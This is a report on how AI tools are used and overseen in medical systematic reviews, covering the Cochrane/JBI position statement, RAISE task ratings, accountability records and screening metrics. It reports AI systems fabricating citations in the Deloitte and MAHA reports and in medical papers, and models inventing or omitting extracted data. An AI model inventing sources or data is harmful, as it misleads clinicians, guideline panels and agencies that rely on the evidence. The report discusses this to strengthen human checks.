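# Expert review and institutional approval of AI-assisted medical evidence

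## How medical evidence is reviewed and where AI enters

A systematic review gathers every study that bears on a stated question, appraises each one and combines the results using methods the reviewers set in advance. Guideline panels and drug-coverage agencies rely on such reviews because one trial is often too small, or its participants too different from the patients concerned, to settle a question. The work is slow and expensive. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, cite a mean of 67.3 weeks from registration to publication across 195 reviews, with five authors per team, and an estimated personnel cost of about $141,000 per review. Most AI tools for reviewers are meant to reduce the hours this work takes.

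### One question, from protocol to recommendation

In October 2025, Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, published its findings on the benefits and harms of semaglutide for adults living with obesity. Semaglutide is a drug that mimics a gut hormone and reduces appetite. The World Health Organization (WHO) provided funding for the work. Cochrane's *Is semaglutide an effective weight-loss treatment for adults living with obesity* gives the findings in plain language.

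The reviewers began with a protocol, published in September 2022. A protocol names the population, intervention, comparison and outcomes (PICO), which become the eligibility criteria for studies. Here the comparisons were placebo, lifestyle changes and other weight-loss drugs, and the outcomes ranged from body weight to death. The reviewers did not examine what happens after people stop taking the drug, and no later stage can correct such an omission. Khalil (2026), in *Where human judgement matters*, argues that automation moves responsibility for such choices to the design of the review, "where it is easier to overlook".

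The search comes next. Wills (2026), in *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools*, lists its steps: preliminary searches, a full strategy, peer review of that strategy, edits, and translation of its syntax and subject headings from one database to another. The semaglutide reviewers searched four databases and two trial registries, up to 17 December 2024.

Reviewers screen search results first by title and abstract, then by full text. *The safety and efficacy of semaglutide in people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders* included three trials with 258 participants, after the researchers started with 253 records, screened 148 titles and abstracts, and read 11 full texts. Cochrane's larger review included 18 trials with 27,949 participants, but only two of those trials supplied the results beyond 24 months. If a screener had missed one of them, the long-term findings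 would have come from a single trial.

Reviewers then extract the doses, numbers of participants and results from each included paper into a structured table. They also assess risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in a trial's design or conduct distorted its result. The usual tool for randomised trials, Cochrane's RoB 2, covers randomisation, departures from the assigned treatment, missing outcome data, how outcomes were measured and selective reporting.

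Meta-analysis combines the extracted results into a weighted average:

pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²)

Here yᵢ is the effect in trial i, SEᵢ is the standard error of that effect (its statistical imprecision), and τ² is the variation in true effects between trials. Suppose one trial finds 10 percentage points more weight loss than placebo with a standard error of 1, another finds 12 points with a standard error of 2, and τ² is zero. The weights are 1 and 0.25, and the pooled effect is 10.4 points. A sign error in one extracted number directly changes that average.

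Reviewers still have to judge how far to trust the pooled figure. Most use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies' patients or treatments differ from those in the question), imprecision and publication bias (unwelcome results tend to stay unpublished). Cochrane words its findings to match the rating. Semaglutide "leads to" more weight loss up to 24 months (high certainty), and weight loss "probably" continues after that (moderate certainty). The manufacturer's involvement in 17 of the 18 trials also limited the reviewers' confidence.

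A guideline panel turns certainty ratings into advice, and it considers more than the evidence of a treatment's effects. In December 2025 WHO recommended that adults with obesity may use GLP-1 therapies, the drug class that includes semaglutide, as long-term treatment. *WHO issues new global guidelines on GLP-1 RA use for adults*, from the industry newsletter Close Concerns, describes the supporting evidence as moderate certainty, but WHO made the recommendation conditional rather than strong. *WHO issues global guideline on the use of GLP-1 medicines*, from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, gives the reasons: limited long-term data, uncertainty over maintenance and discontinuation, current prices, unprepared health systems and possible effects on equity.

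Insurers and national agencies use the same effect estimates to decide whether to cover a drug and for whom. They also consider its price, the length of treatment and any costs it averts. Cochrane's reviewers judged that semaglutide likely makes little or no difference to major cardiovascular events in the long term, so an economic model that assumed the drug prevents many heart attacks would need other evidence.

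### Why two people do the same job

Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* requires at least two people to judge each study's eligibility independently, and the team to decide in advance how it will resolve disagreements. *4.2.6 Selection of studies*, from the manual of JBI, another international evidence organisation, specifies that disagreements be resolved by consensus or by a third reviewer. Using two reviewers guards against mistakes and one person's biases. In the schizophrenia review, two researchers assessed risk of bias separately, with a senior colleague available to settle disagreements, and they agreed on everything.

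Having two people screen each record can reduce the number of relevant records missed. A single screener who overlooks 10% of relevant records loses 5 out of 50. If two screeners each overlook 10%, their misses are independent, and an adjudicator correctly keeps every relevant record that either one kept, the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or half a record out of 50. The gain depends on independence because two people who misread an ambiguous criterion in the same way will miss the same studies, so the second screener won't reduce the loss.

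*meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a system in which one language model screens every record twice. The paper calls the comparison between passes "test-retest reliability" because it measures how stable the model's decisions are, and says this does not replace independent dual review. Using different models helps only partly. In *LUMEN*, Huang and Lin (2026) tested three single models and a two-model arrangement with an arbiter on two collections of records. In each collection, all four missed the same relevant study.

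### Measuring a screener on 1,000 records

Suppose a search returns 1,000 records, of which 50 are relevant, and a tool screens them with these results.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool keeps | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Tool excludes | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant records that the tool keeps, here 45/50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it excludes, here 855/950, also 90%. Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant, here 45/140, or 32%. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 90%, but it is nearly useless here because a tool that excluded every record would score 95% without finding any relevant ones.

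Sensitivity matters most to the conclusion because a wrongly excluded record is usually never recovered, while a wrongly kept one takes a reviewer some time to read. Precision determines the workload, and it depends heavily on how rare relevant records are. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* covers five real reviews, in which relevant studies ranged from 20 among 3,966 records to 70 among 485. In the review with 20 relevant studies, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would keep 18 relevant and about 395 irrelevant records, a precision of about 4%.

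These percentages are estimates. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a sensitivity of 45 out of 50, the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives an interval of 79% to 96%. The interval for specificity is much narrower, 88% to 92%, because it is based on 950 records. With only 20 relevant studies, finding 18 gives an interval for sensitivity of 70% to 97%. To judge how precise a reported 90% sensitivity is, a reader therefore needs to know the number of relevant records, since the total number screened is of little help.

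All the figures also depend on a reference standard, the set of answers the evaluator treats as correct. This is usually the list of studies that earlier human reviewers included, and such lists have errors and limits. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated review of AI persuasion with a published one. The system found five of the seven reference studies and added three others, for a recall of 71.4% and a precision of 62.5%. Two of the additions were reasonable, because one appeared after the published review's cut-off date and the other was a preprint outside its search sources. Counting both as correct raised precision to 87.5%. The team also raised recall to 85.7% by excusing a study whose full text the system could not obtain. That adjustment is harder to accept, because the study was still missing from the analysis.

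### Four classes of tool

Rule-based software applies instructions that people wrote. Removing duplicate records is a typical task. For example, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) merged records from several sources by matching document identifiers and standardised titles. The same input always gives the same output, and a reviewer can inspect the rule.

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, then scores new records. Cochrane has used machine learning since 2016 to identify randomised controlled trials. Each classifier does one task, and a different task requires new labelled data.

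Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, take instructions in ordinary language, but their output is probabilistic, so the same prompt may not give the same answer twice (*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*). In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the inclusion and exclusion criteria of three orthopaedic reviews and had it screen full texts alongside two people.

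An agent is a language model that carries out several steps and chooses some of them itself. In AutoAnalysis, one agent looks for a readable copy of each paper, reads it, applies the eligibility criteria and records a decision with a reason. Many products combine fixed steps with steps the model chooses. PARIS, built by Cruz and colleagues, runs its stages in a set order, but each agent decides how to do its own task and may write and run code. An evaluator therefore has to test the whole system as well as the model inside it.

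### What whole-process systems can do in 2026

Current systems can take a question from search to a pooled estimate and a draft manuscript. Huang and Lin's LUMEN did so for five clinical questions, including antidepressants in older people and SGLT2 inhibitors in heart failure. Each run took 5 to 11 hours and cost $19.51 to $29.04 in model fees, not counting the researchers' time for framing the question and checking the output. For all 13 outcomes that Huang and Lin could compare with published meta-analyses, LUMEN's estimates had the same direction of effect as the published ones, and its four heart-failure hazard ratios were within 1% of the published values.

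Agreement on direction is a weak test, and the heart-failure trials were unusually uniform. Where studies measured outcomes in different ways, LUMEN's results showed more unexplained variation than the published reviews. In the insomnia review, human reviewers had recoded sleep scores as "responded" or "did not respond" to make trials comparable, a clinical judgement that the agents did not make. Extraction also depended on the set-up. When Huang and Lin replaced LUMEN's three extraction passes with a single pass by one model, it produced an odds ratio of 0.88 for a biliary outcome of gallbladder surgery instead of the correct 2.15, reversing the finding.

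AutoAnalysis works on a larger scale and with newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. By October 2026, its agents had screened 15,495 records, included 420 papers and extracted 1,955 effect sizes with minimal human involvement. The cycle repeats on a schedule. AutoAnalysis covers research on human–AI collaboration, so it offers only indirect evidence about clinical trials. An auditing agent from a different model family checked 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. This is encouraging, but a sample that small is compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their human checks, which also covered 30 papers per stage, as a sanity check.

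A pooled estimate can be numerically close to the published one and still lead to a different conclusion. Taherinezhad and colleagues report that AutoSynthesis's estimate differed from the published effect by about 0.12 on a standardised scale, within the tolerance of 0.20. The published effect was 0.020, which is practically zero. The automated estimate was 0.143, with a confidence interval from 0.059 to 0.226, which a reader would take as evidence that AI-written messages persuade better.

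Xie, Su and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSyn*, found much weaker performance on 86 published meta-analyses. Retrieval gave the models 91.7% of the reference studies, yet the best final report listed only 51.2%. Even when given only the reference studies, GPT-5.4 listed just 48.0%. These systems mostly wrote a report in one step from titles and abstracts, using older models than those in AutoAnalysis, so current tools may do better. Still, the results show that success at one stage does not ensure success at the next. Lin and Yeh make the same point with a deliberately crude calculation. If ten stages are each 95% accurate, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, overall accuracy is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

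Designers respond by adding points where a person must decide. Meta-pipe has five, from defining the question to interpreting the results, though Lin and Yeh report no validation data. PARIS has three, and when Cruz and colleagues audited two PARIS runs, they found counts that changed between agents and checkpoint decisions that were unrecorded or delegated. A guideline panel that receives such a review cannot infer from a checkpoint that anyone exercised judgement there. The panel needs to know who accepts responsibility for each output, and the institution behind it must decide what evidence is enough to let its reviewers use the tool.

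## Who is accountable and who signs off

Review authors are accountable for all of a systematic review, including the parts that a machine drafted. The *Generative AI Policy* of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) rules out listing a tool as a co-author because a tool cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. But responsibility is harder to exercise than to accept, because an author may be unable to see why a model excluded a study, and a guideline panel may not know that anyone used a model.

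### The joint position statement of November 2025

Cochrane and JBI issued common rules with the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews on social policy, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, give six key messages:

1. Reviewers are ultimately responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI and compliance with legal and ethical standards.
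2. The four organisations support the aims of RAISE, a set of recommendations on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis.
3. Reviewers may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review.
4. Humans should oversee its use.
5. Reviewers should fully report any AI that makes or suggests judgements.
6. Developers should follow RAISE and publish the information reviewers need to decide whether to use a tool.

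The third message matters most in practice because it puts the burden of proof on the reviewer. Flemyng and colleagues set no maximum error rate. They ask authors to consider who will use the review, how much error its conclusions can tolerate and what safeguards are available. The alternative to AI matters too. In rapid reviews, one person often screens the abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Adding AI as a second screener could reduce that risk.

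Authors must declare AI that contributed to any of these judgements:

- whether a study is eligible
- appraisal of a study, including its risk of bias
- extraction of bibliographic, numerical or qualitative data
- synthesis of data from two or more studies
- certainty of evidence, including GRADE ratings
- text on the strength of the evidence or its implications, and plain-language summaries

Authors generally don't need to list AI that only corrected spelling, grammar or structure, but individual journals can be stricter. Dankel, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *In safe hands*, write that *JBI Evidence Synthesis* asks authors to declare even help with grammar.

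A full declaration gives the tool's name, version and date of use, its purpose, the evidence that justifies using it, the authors' interests in it, its funding and its limitations. Authors should also describe how they verified the outputs and, where practical, share their prompts, data and code.

The decision to use AI belongs in the protocol, and the statement includes a fill-in template for it. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, present a newer version that adds the degree of human oversight. A completed entry for an invented tool might read:

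> We will use ExtractTool 3.2 (January 2027), developed by Example Ltd, to draft outcome data from trial reports. We will follow the user guide and also instruct the tool to give the page and table for every number. One author will check every number against the paper and log each correction. Two published evaluations of the tool cover drug trials in English. We will also compare the tool with two independent extractors on our first ten trials. The tool handles crossover trials poorly, so we will extract those by hand. Supplement 2 contains the prompts and the comparison.

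The statement is an agreed policy of the four organisations. Their own leaders peer reviewed it, and Flemyng and colleagues declare that nine of its 13 authors also wrote RAISE.

### How RAISE assigns responsibilities

Thomas (2025), in *Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE)*, recalls that RAISE began with people repeatedly asking which AI tool to use and when, which its founders could not answer because the evidence was too limited. Developers were also producing tools that were unfit for the purpose. STARDIT's *Responsible AI use in Evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* (2026), a public record of the project, dates its start to February 2023 and lists no single commercial AI funder.

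The team began with an online survey that drew 164 responses, according to Thomas and Hair in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. It posted one draft paper in September 2024, took comments online and in webinars, and replaced the draft with three papers in summer 2025. More than 30 people from evidence organisations joined the original leaders. The team has since revised the papers twice and submitted them to the journal *Research Synthesis Methods*.

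The first paper gives recommendations by role. Reviewers remain responsible for the synthesis, and should report their AI use and comply with the law. Methodologists should evaluate tools impartially and openly, and develop standards. Organisations that produce reviews should write AI standards into their policies, support their reviewers and monitor the AI in use, so telling their authors that they are responsible is not enough. Developers should design and test their tools openly, disclose limitations and interests, and keep monitoring the tools after release.

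RAISE has no body that inspects products for compliance. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* describes how the company's products align with the framework, and states that the company is neither endorsed by RAISE nor affiliated with it. A buyer should treat such a page as the vendor's own assessment.

### Declaring AI use and interests in AI tools

Cochrane requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a review. Its review-writing software has a heading for this, which became mandatory for reviews of interventions submitted from 5 January 2026 and for other types from 4 May, according to Cochrane's *Author Digest, March 2026* (2026). Since 4 May, authors have also had to submit a form declaring any financial or non-financial interest in the AI tools they used for the review or the manuscript.

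Under Cochrane's policy, only an interest directly relevant to the review's subject may count as a potential conflict. Suppose an author of a review on obesity drugs owns shares in the company that made the review's screening tool. The author must declare the shares, but Cochrane does not have to manage them as a conflict. That seems too lenient if the same author judged whether the tool was good enough. The founders of RAISE have such interests too. Thomas leads development of EPPI-Reviewer, a software package for reviews, and declares this role.

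Other medical journals are tightening their rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added a section on AI use to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). The Philippine surgical journal PJOHNS, in its policy *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asks for the full prompt behind any research result, with the time and date of the query.

AI disclosures have so far given readers little to check. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure* (Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues) examined 188 reviews with a dedicated AI statement. Authors had used AI for writing in 92% of them, but too few shared their prompts or described how people had validated the output. Because the sample included only reviews with a statement, it cannot show how often authors use AI without declaring it.

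### What each person can inspect

The person who checks an extracted number can see both the number and the paper, and accepts that they match. The checker trusts that the paper's results are reported honestly and that the tool did not miss a more suitable result elsewhere in the paper.

The review's authors accept responsibility for the whole review. They can inspect the protocol, the search, the included papers and any prompts and outputs they saved. They usually cannot see the model's training data or the patient-level data behind a published trial. ICMJE now recommends that all of a study's authors be able to examine the data supporting its results, but this does not extend to people who later review the published paper.

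A journal editor is accountable for the decision to publish. The editor has the manuscript, the protocol, the declarations and any supplementary files, but rarely has time to extract the data again. Dankel and colleagues, who work on JBI's journal, acknowledge that every journal depends on trust in its authors, editors and peer reviewers. Their journal forbids peer reviewers to upload manuscripts to AI, and it drops reviewers from its list if it suspects they used AI to generate their comments.

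Guideline panels are responsible for turning evidence into advice. They typically work from summary tables, trusting both the trials and other people's screening and extraction. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent research papers. Clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. If a paper is fraudulent, a reviewer can extract every number correctly and still mislead the panel.

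The joint statement does not require panels to sign off. A panel can still ask before it votes which steps used AI and who checked the results for the critical outcomes.

An agency that issues guidance or pays for a drug is accountable for that decision. It sees the finished report and, if its contract or rules allow, can demand the working files and commission a recheck. If it never asks for the files, it is trusting everyone who prepared and approved the report. Some agencies, including England's NICE, have rules for the use of AI in evidence that companies submit.

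Developers are accountable for the accuracy of their documentation and performance claims. They can test the model directly, but they seldom see how a particular team used it and won't know if a number in that team's review is wrong.

### Following one wrong number

Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to a drug and 1,000 to placebo. Later, 40 people on the drug and 20 on placebo have gallbladder surgery. The paper's table puts placebo in the first column, but an AI tool treats that column as the drug group and swaps the two groups' results.

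| | Drug | Placebo | Difference per 1,000 people (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Correct | 40 | 20 | 20 more operations (5 to 35 more) |
| AI draft | 20 | 40 | 20 fewer operations (5 to 35 fewer) |

No other trial reports this outcome, so the team can't catch the error by comparing trials. The checker has the best chance of finding it because they have the paper open. A checker who only confirms that "20" and "40" appear in the table will still pass the draft, so the check must include the column headings. If the team checks a random 20% of items, it has an 80% chance of skipping this one.

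The authors have a second chance to catch the error when they write the results. The trial's text probably reports more operations among patients on the drug, and anyone who rereads it will see that it contradicts the extracted data. The statistical software will calculate the wrong difference without a warning. GRADE offers little protection either, because its ratings apply to the evidence as extracted, which here is a randomised trial with a seemingly clear benefit.

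A peer reviewer at the journal who knows the drug class might find the benefit surprising. The reviewer could check it in a minute using a published extraction table with page numbers, but without one would have to find the trial and repeat the extraction.

The guideline panel then treats a reduction in operations as one reason to recommend the drug. A clinician on the panel who has seen gallbladder problems in patients taking it could object. If nobody does, an agency planning treatment for 50,000 people will budget for 1,000 fewer operations when it should expect 1,000 more. The agency's analysts could catch the error by comparing the review with the drug regulator's safety assessment.

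The developer could not have seen this mistake, but testing might have shown that the tool sometimes swaps trial arms. If that result had been published, the checker would have known to look at the headings.

### A record for each sign-off

A signature is useful later only if it shows what the signer accepted and on what basis. *ARISMA* (2026), a proposed framework for AI-assisted reviews, likewise relies on provenance (a record of where each item came from) and on documents an auditor can follow. The joint statement does not prescribe a full set of sign-offs, but an institution could apply its principles as follows.

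| Person | What they sign for | Record kept |
|---|---|---|
| Information specialist | Any search strategy AI drafted or translated | Final strategy, edits, date run |
| Data checker | Each AI-drafted number | Page and table, AI value, final value, initials, date |
| Adjudicator | Each settled disagreement | Both answers, decision, reason |
| Lead author | The whole review and the decision to use AI | Protocol, changes to it, AI disclosure, interests |
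| Journal editor | The decision to publish | Peer reviews, declarations, queries and replies |
| Panel chair | The evidence accepted and the recommendation | Review version used, minutes, reasons |
| Responsible official at the agency | The decision to issue guidance or pay | Decision memo, verification log, later corrections |
| Named manager at the developer | Stated performance of a specific version | Evaluation report, known faults, change notices |

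In a small team, one person may sign several rows. The data checker's row needs the most detail because nobody who signs later is likely to open the same table in the paper.

### Two official reports with false citations

Newfoundland and Labrador paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars for a health workforce plan, which the province published in May 2025. In November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations in the 526-page document to papers that did not exist or reporters could not find. One of these papers supposedly showed that retention incentives for rural nurses save money. Martha MacLeod, whom the citation named as a co-author, said the team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one.

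AI's role in this case is partly known. According to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, Deloitte told the newspaper that it had not used AI to write the report but had "selectively used" it to support a small number of citations. The firm accepted full responsibility for its work, including the citations, and maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. That assurance is hard to accept for a cost claim that cites a nonexistent study, unless the firm can supply other evidence.

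Somebody at Deloitte should have opened each cited paper and confirmed that it supported the sentence citing it, and the health department could have required a log of those checks before accepting the report. Instead, the province asked for a review of the whole report after news of the false citations appeared, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*.

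The "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report, released by a US presidential commission in May 2025, had similar faults. According to Gizmodo, reporters from the news outlet NOTUS spent five days checking its 522 citations and found at least seven studies that did not appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as first author of one, told NOTUS that it was not a real paper. PolitiFact's *MAHA report AI fake citations* instead counts four of the seven as invented titles and three as misdescribed studies.

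Some of the studies cited in the report were real but did not support its claims. According to Fortune (2025), Mariana Figueiro told NOTUS that the commission had cited the wrong journal for a study of screen time and sleep, and had presented it as research on children when the participants were college students. Software that looks up titles can catch an invented paper, but a person or a separately checked tool has to read the study to find that its participants were misdescribed.

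It is not known whether AI wrote any of the MAHA text. Some of its web links contained "oaicite", which eWeek's *Alleged AI Controversy* describes as a citation marker used by OpenAI models. This is strong evidence that somebody used an OpenAI product to find some of the references. Undark's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025) reports that the White House blamed "formatting issues" and declined to comment on AI. Officials replaced the seven citations within hours. The BMJ's *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* notes that they logged the changes at first but later stopped. As a result, a reader can no longer tell from the document what the commission originally relied on.

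Neither document was a systematic review, but fabricated references also reach peer-reviewed medical papers. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, led a check of about 2.5 million papers. *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language interview, reports that the check found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. Journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. The checking system was 91% accurate, so the counts are approximate. Topaz began the work after a chatbot added a false reference to a commentary. Topaz missed it when checking the citations, but a journal editor caught it.

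### Can authors answer for a model they cannot inspect?

A sceptic can argue that author responsibility means little when the model is proprietary. The company keeps the model's training data and internal workings private and may change the model without notice, so the author takes the blame for errors that nobody outside the company could foresee. The joint statement also sets no penalty for an author who fails to meet this responsibility.

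The objection is weak wherever the author can check the output. An author can check a figure of 40 operations against the paper, or confirm that a cited study exists, without knowing how the model works. The author also decides whether to use the tool, and the joint statement explicitly makes that decision part of the author's responsibility.

Screening is harder. In the earlier example of 1,000 records, the tool excluded 860, including five relevant ones. To be sure of finding those five, the authors would have to read all 860, which is the work they wanted to avoid. They have to rely instead on an estimate of how often the tool misses relevant studies, and they need the developer's help to judge that estimate.

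This is why Flemyng and colleagues call on developers to publish how a tool works, its terms of use, its evaluations, the data behind them, and its known limitations and biases. They advise review authors to consider any evaluations by independent methodologists, and to trust a result more when the test data resemble their own review. If doubt remains, review authors may need to pilot the tool on their own records.

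Publishing evaluations only partly answers the objection. An evaluation gives a tool's average performance on other people's reviews, often for an older version, and the four organisations cannot force a company to release one. They do have leverage over authors, who cannot meet the third key message without evidence. According to Flemyng and Lenkewitz, a team has reason to consider not proceeding if a tool lacks published validation in a relevant context, if nobody can audit its outputs, or if its developer does not answer questions. A team that still wants to use such a tool can limit what the result is for. *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues* (2026) describes RAISE guidance that allows researchers to use an AI-built overview of unproven accuracy for exploratory and supplementary purposes, such as choosing where to commission a full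 review, but not as the basis for a decision.

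## Dividing review tasks between AI and experts

Review teams have to decide how much of each task to leave to AI. RAISE 3, the third RAISE paper, advises them on selecting and using tools. Its 2026 version rates each combination of task and type of tool, so one product can have several ratings. Cochrane reproduces the five ratings, and Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* sets out what authors must disclose under each.

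| Rating | What the team may do with the output | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use it directly, allowing for known limitations and biases | A brief justification |
| Human verification required | Use it after a person has checked it, which typically means reading all of it | How people checked it, and why that was enough |
| Requires validation within the review | Use it if a test inside this review shows adequate performance, for example comparable to people | The full test method and justification |
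| Exploratory and supplementary use | Treat it as a starting point and rework it extensively, or add it to an established method without replacing that method | The same as for validation |
| Not acceptable for use | Nothing, because its limitations are too serious | Not applicable |

Flemyng, who heads editorial policy at Cochrane, writes that all tools built on large language models currently fall under "proceed with mitigations". The review team must either verify a tool's outputs or test the tool in a study within a review.

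### Ratings for each stage

Cochrane has published the RAISE 3 entries for protocols and early searching. The later entries below follow Nested Knowledge's summary, with some examples from Thomas and Hair. Nested Knowledge sells tools for most of these tasks and warns that its interpretation may differ from the intended one. A team should therefore check a rating against RAISE 3 before citing it in a protocol.

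| Task | Type of tool | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulating the question | Language model | Human verification | Suggestions may be incomplete, irrelevant or repeat past reviews |
| Drafting the protocol | Language model | Human verification | The model supplies an outline that authors must complete |
| Exploring the literature | Topic modelling, agents | Acceptable | The results only help the team learn the field |
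| Finding search terms | Rule-based | Acceptable | Word counts add terms to those found by other methods |
| Writing the main search | Language model | Exploratory and supplementary | Some AI search tools return fewer than half the studies a traditional search finds |
| Translating a search for another database | Language model | Human verification | A specialist can compare the two versions line by line |
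| Screening | Classifier or language model | Validation within the review | Performance depends on the prompt and the examples supplied |
| Data extraction | Language model | Validation within the review | Models can invent or omit data, and accuracy in one field may not carry over to another |
| Risk of bias | Language model | Validation within the review, as a supplement to human judgement | People often disagree, so reliable reference answers are scarce |
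| Meta-analysis | Rule-based statistical software | Acceptable | The software applies a known formula, and the team can document its settings |
| Combining results across studies | Language model | Not acceptable | Summarising text does not establish whether the studies can validly be combined |
| Interpreting the overall findings | Language model | Exploratory and supplementary | Models are better suited to summarising simple elements of one study |

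The rating for literature-exploring agents can be reconciled with Flemyng's rule for language models because the team uses an agent to get a sense of the field, then runs a formal search that does not depend on what the agent found.

Thomas and Hair explain the "not acceptable" rating with the phrase "Summarisation is not synthesis". A model given ten abstracts can write that most trials found a benefit, even if the trials measured different outcomes and the largest one found none. A language model may still write code for a meta-analysis, as long as a reviewer has the statistical knowledge to check it.

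RAISE allows a team to use extracted data without checking every item if the tool passes a test within the review. Two other frameworks are stricter in places. *ARISMA* requires a person to confirm every number that enters a synthesis against its source, and allows quick checks only for descriptive items such as country or study design. *GUEST*, a set of guidelines for software-engineering reviews (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), limits AI to checking human work in qualitative synthesis and bias assessment, partly because software engineering has no agreed instruments for judging bias. That reason is weaker in medicine, which has RoB 2, but ARISMA's rule for numbers suits drug reviews well because swapping two columns of data can reverse a finding.

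### Why verification and validation are different duties

Verification means checking particular outputs before using them. If a model drafts a 150-word paragraph about a trial, a reviewer can compare it with the paper and correct it. The reviewer then knows that this paragraph is right, whatever the tool's average accuracy, but needs to check the next one in the same way.

Reading 9,000 excluded abstracts at 30 seconds each would take 75 hours, so the team validates the screening tool on a sample instead. People screen the sample without seeing the model's answers, and the team compares the two sets of decisions to judge whether to accept the model's decisions on the rest.

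Validating a tool on a sample estimates how often it is wrong, but doesn't correct its errors outside that sample. A tool with a true sensitivity of 95% will miss about one in 20 relevant studies, and the team won't know which ones. There is no agreed standard for how well a tool must perform, so the team has to set its own threshold before it sees the results.

In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, researchers tested GPT-4o on a living review, which is updated as new studies appear. They refined their instructions to the model using 1,045 records from the review, which covers drug treatments for anhedonia (the loss of pleasure). They then tested the instructions on the other 11,939 records and on two later updates. Testing on separate records matters because instructions tuned to particular records will look better on those records than on new ones.

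The model kept every study that the reviewers eventually included. It kept between 58% and 100% of the records that people had passed at the abstract stage, but this is less worrying because the reviewers excluded the lost records after reading the full texts. However, the test needed human decisions on every record, so it saved no work in the original review. Validation on this scale is worthwhile when the team can reuse the instructions for future updates.

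### Four working arrangements

If two people screen all 5,000 abstracts from a search and a third settles the 10% on which they disagree, the team makes 10,500 human decisions. Each of the following arrangements reduces that number in a different way.

#### AI as second reviewer

One person screens all 5,000 abstracts without seeing the AI's answers, while the AI applies the same criteria. Software lists the disagreements, and a second person resolves them. If the first person and the AI disagree on 10% of the abstracts, people make 5,000 + 500 = 5,500 decisions in total.

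Using AI as a second check on human screening suits reviews in which a missed study could change a recommendation, as well as rapid reviews that have the resources for only one human screener. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, encourage such rapid review teams to use AI this way, for example to re-examine the abstracts that the person excluded. *Defining Human-in-the-Loop in AI-Augmented Screening* cites a precedent in health technology assessment, a submission to NICE that used AI as the second reviewer.

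The arrangement misses a relevant study when the person and the model both exclude it, because they don't disagree. It is also much less useful if the person sees the model's answer before deciding.

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared human and LLM screening of 1,131 abstracts about the social meaning of gaze. A lead reviewer, a team of four assistants and two runs of GPT-5.4 each kept 82% to 83% of the 316 studies that proved eligible. The two GPT-5.4 runs used the same instructions but disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. A second screening can therefore recover eligible studies even when its average performance is no better than the first. The true miss rate may be higher, because 209 abstracts never went forward to full-text review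 and any eligible studies among them were not counted.

#### AI drafts and a person checks everything

The AI proposes an answer and points to the supporting passage. A person opens the source, then accepts or corrects the answer. For screening, this takes 5,000 human decisions if the checker has the final say, only 500 fewer than with AI as second reviewer. For most screening, that saving doesn't justify losing an independent human judgement.

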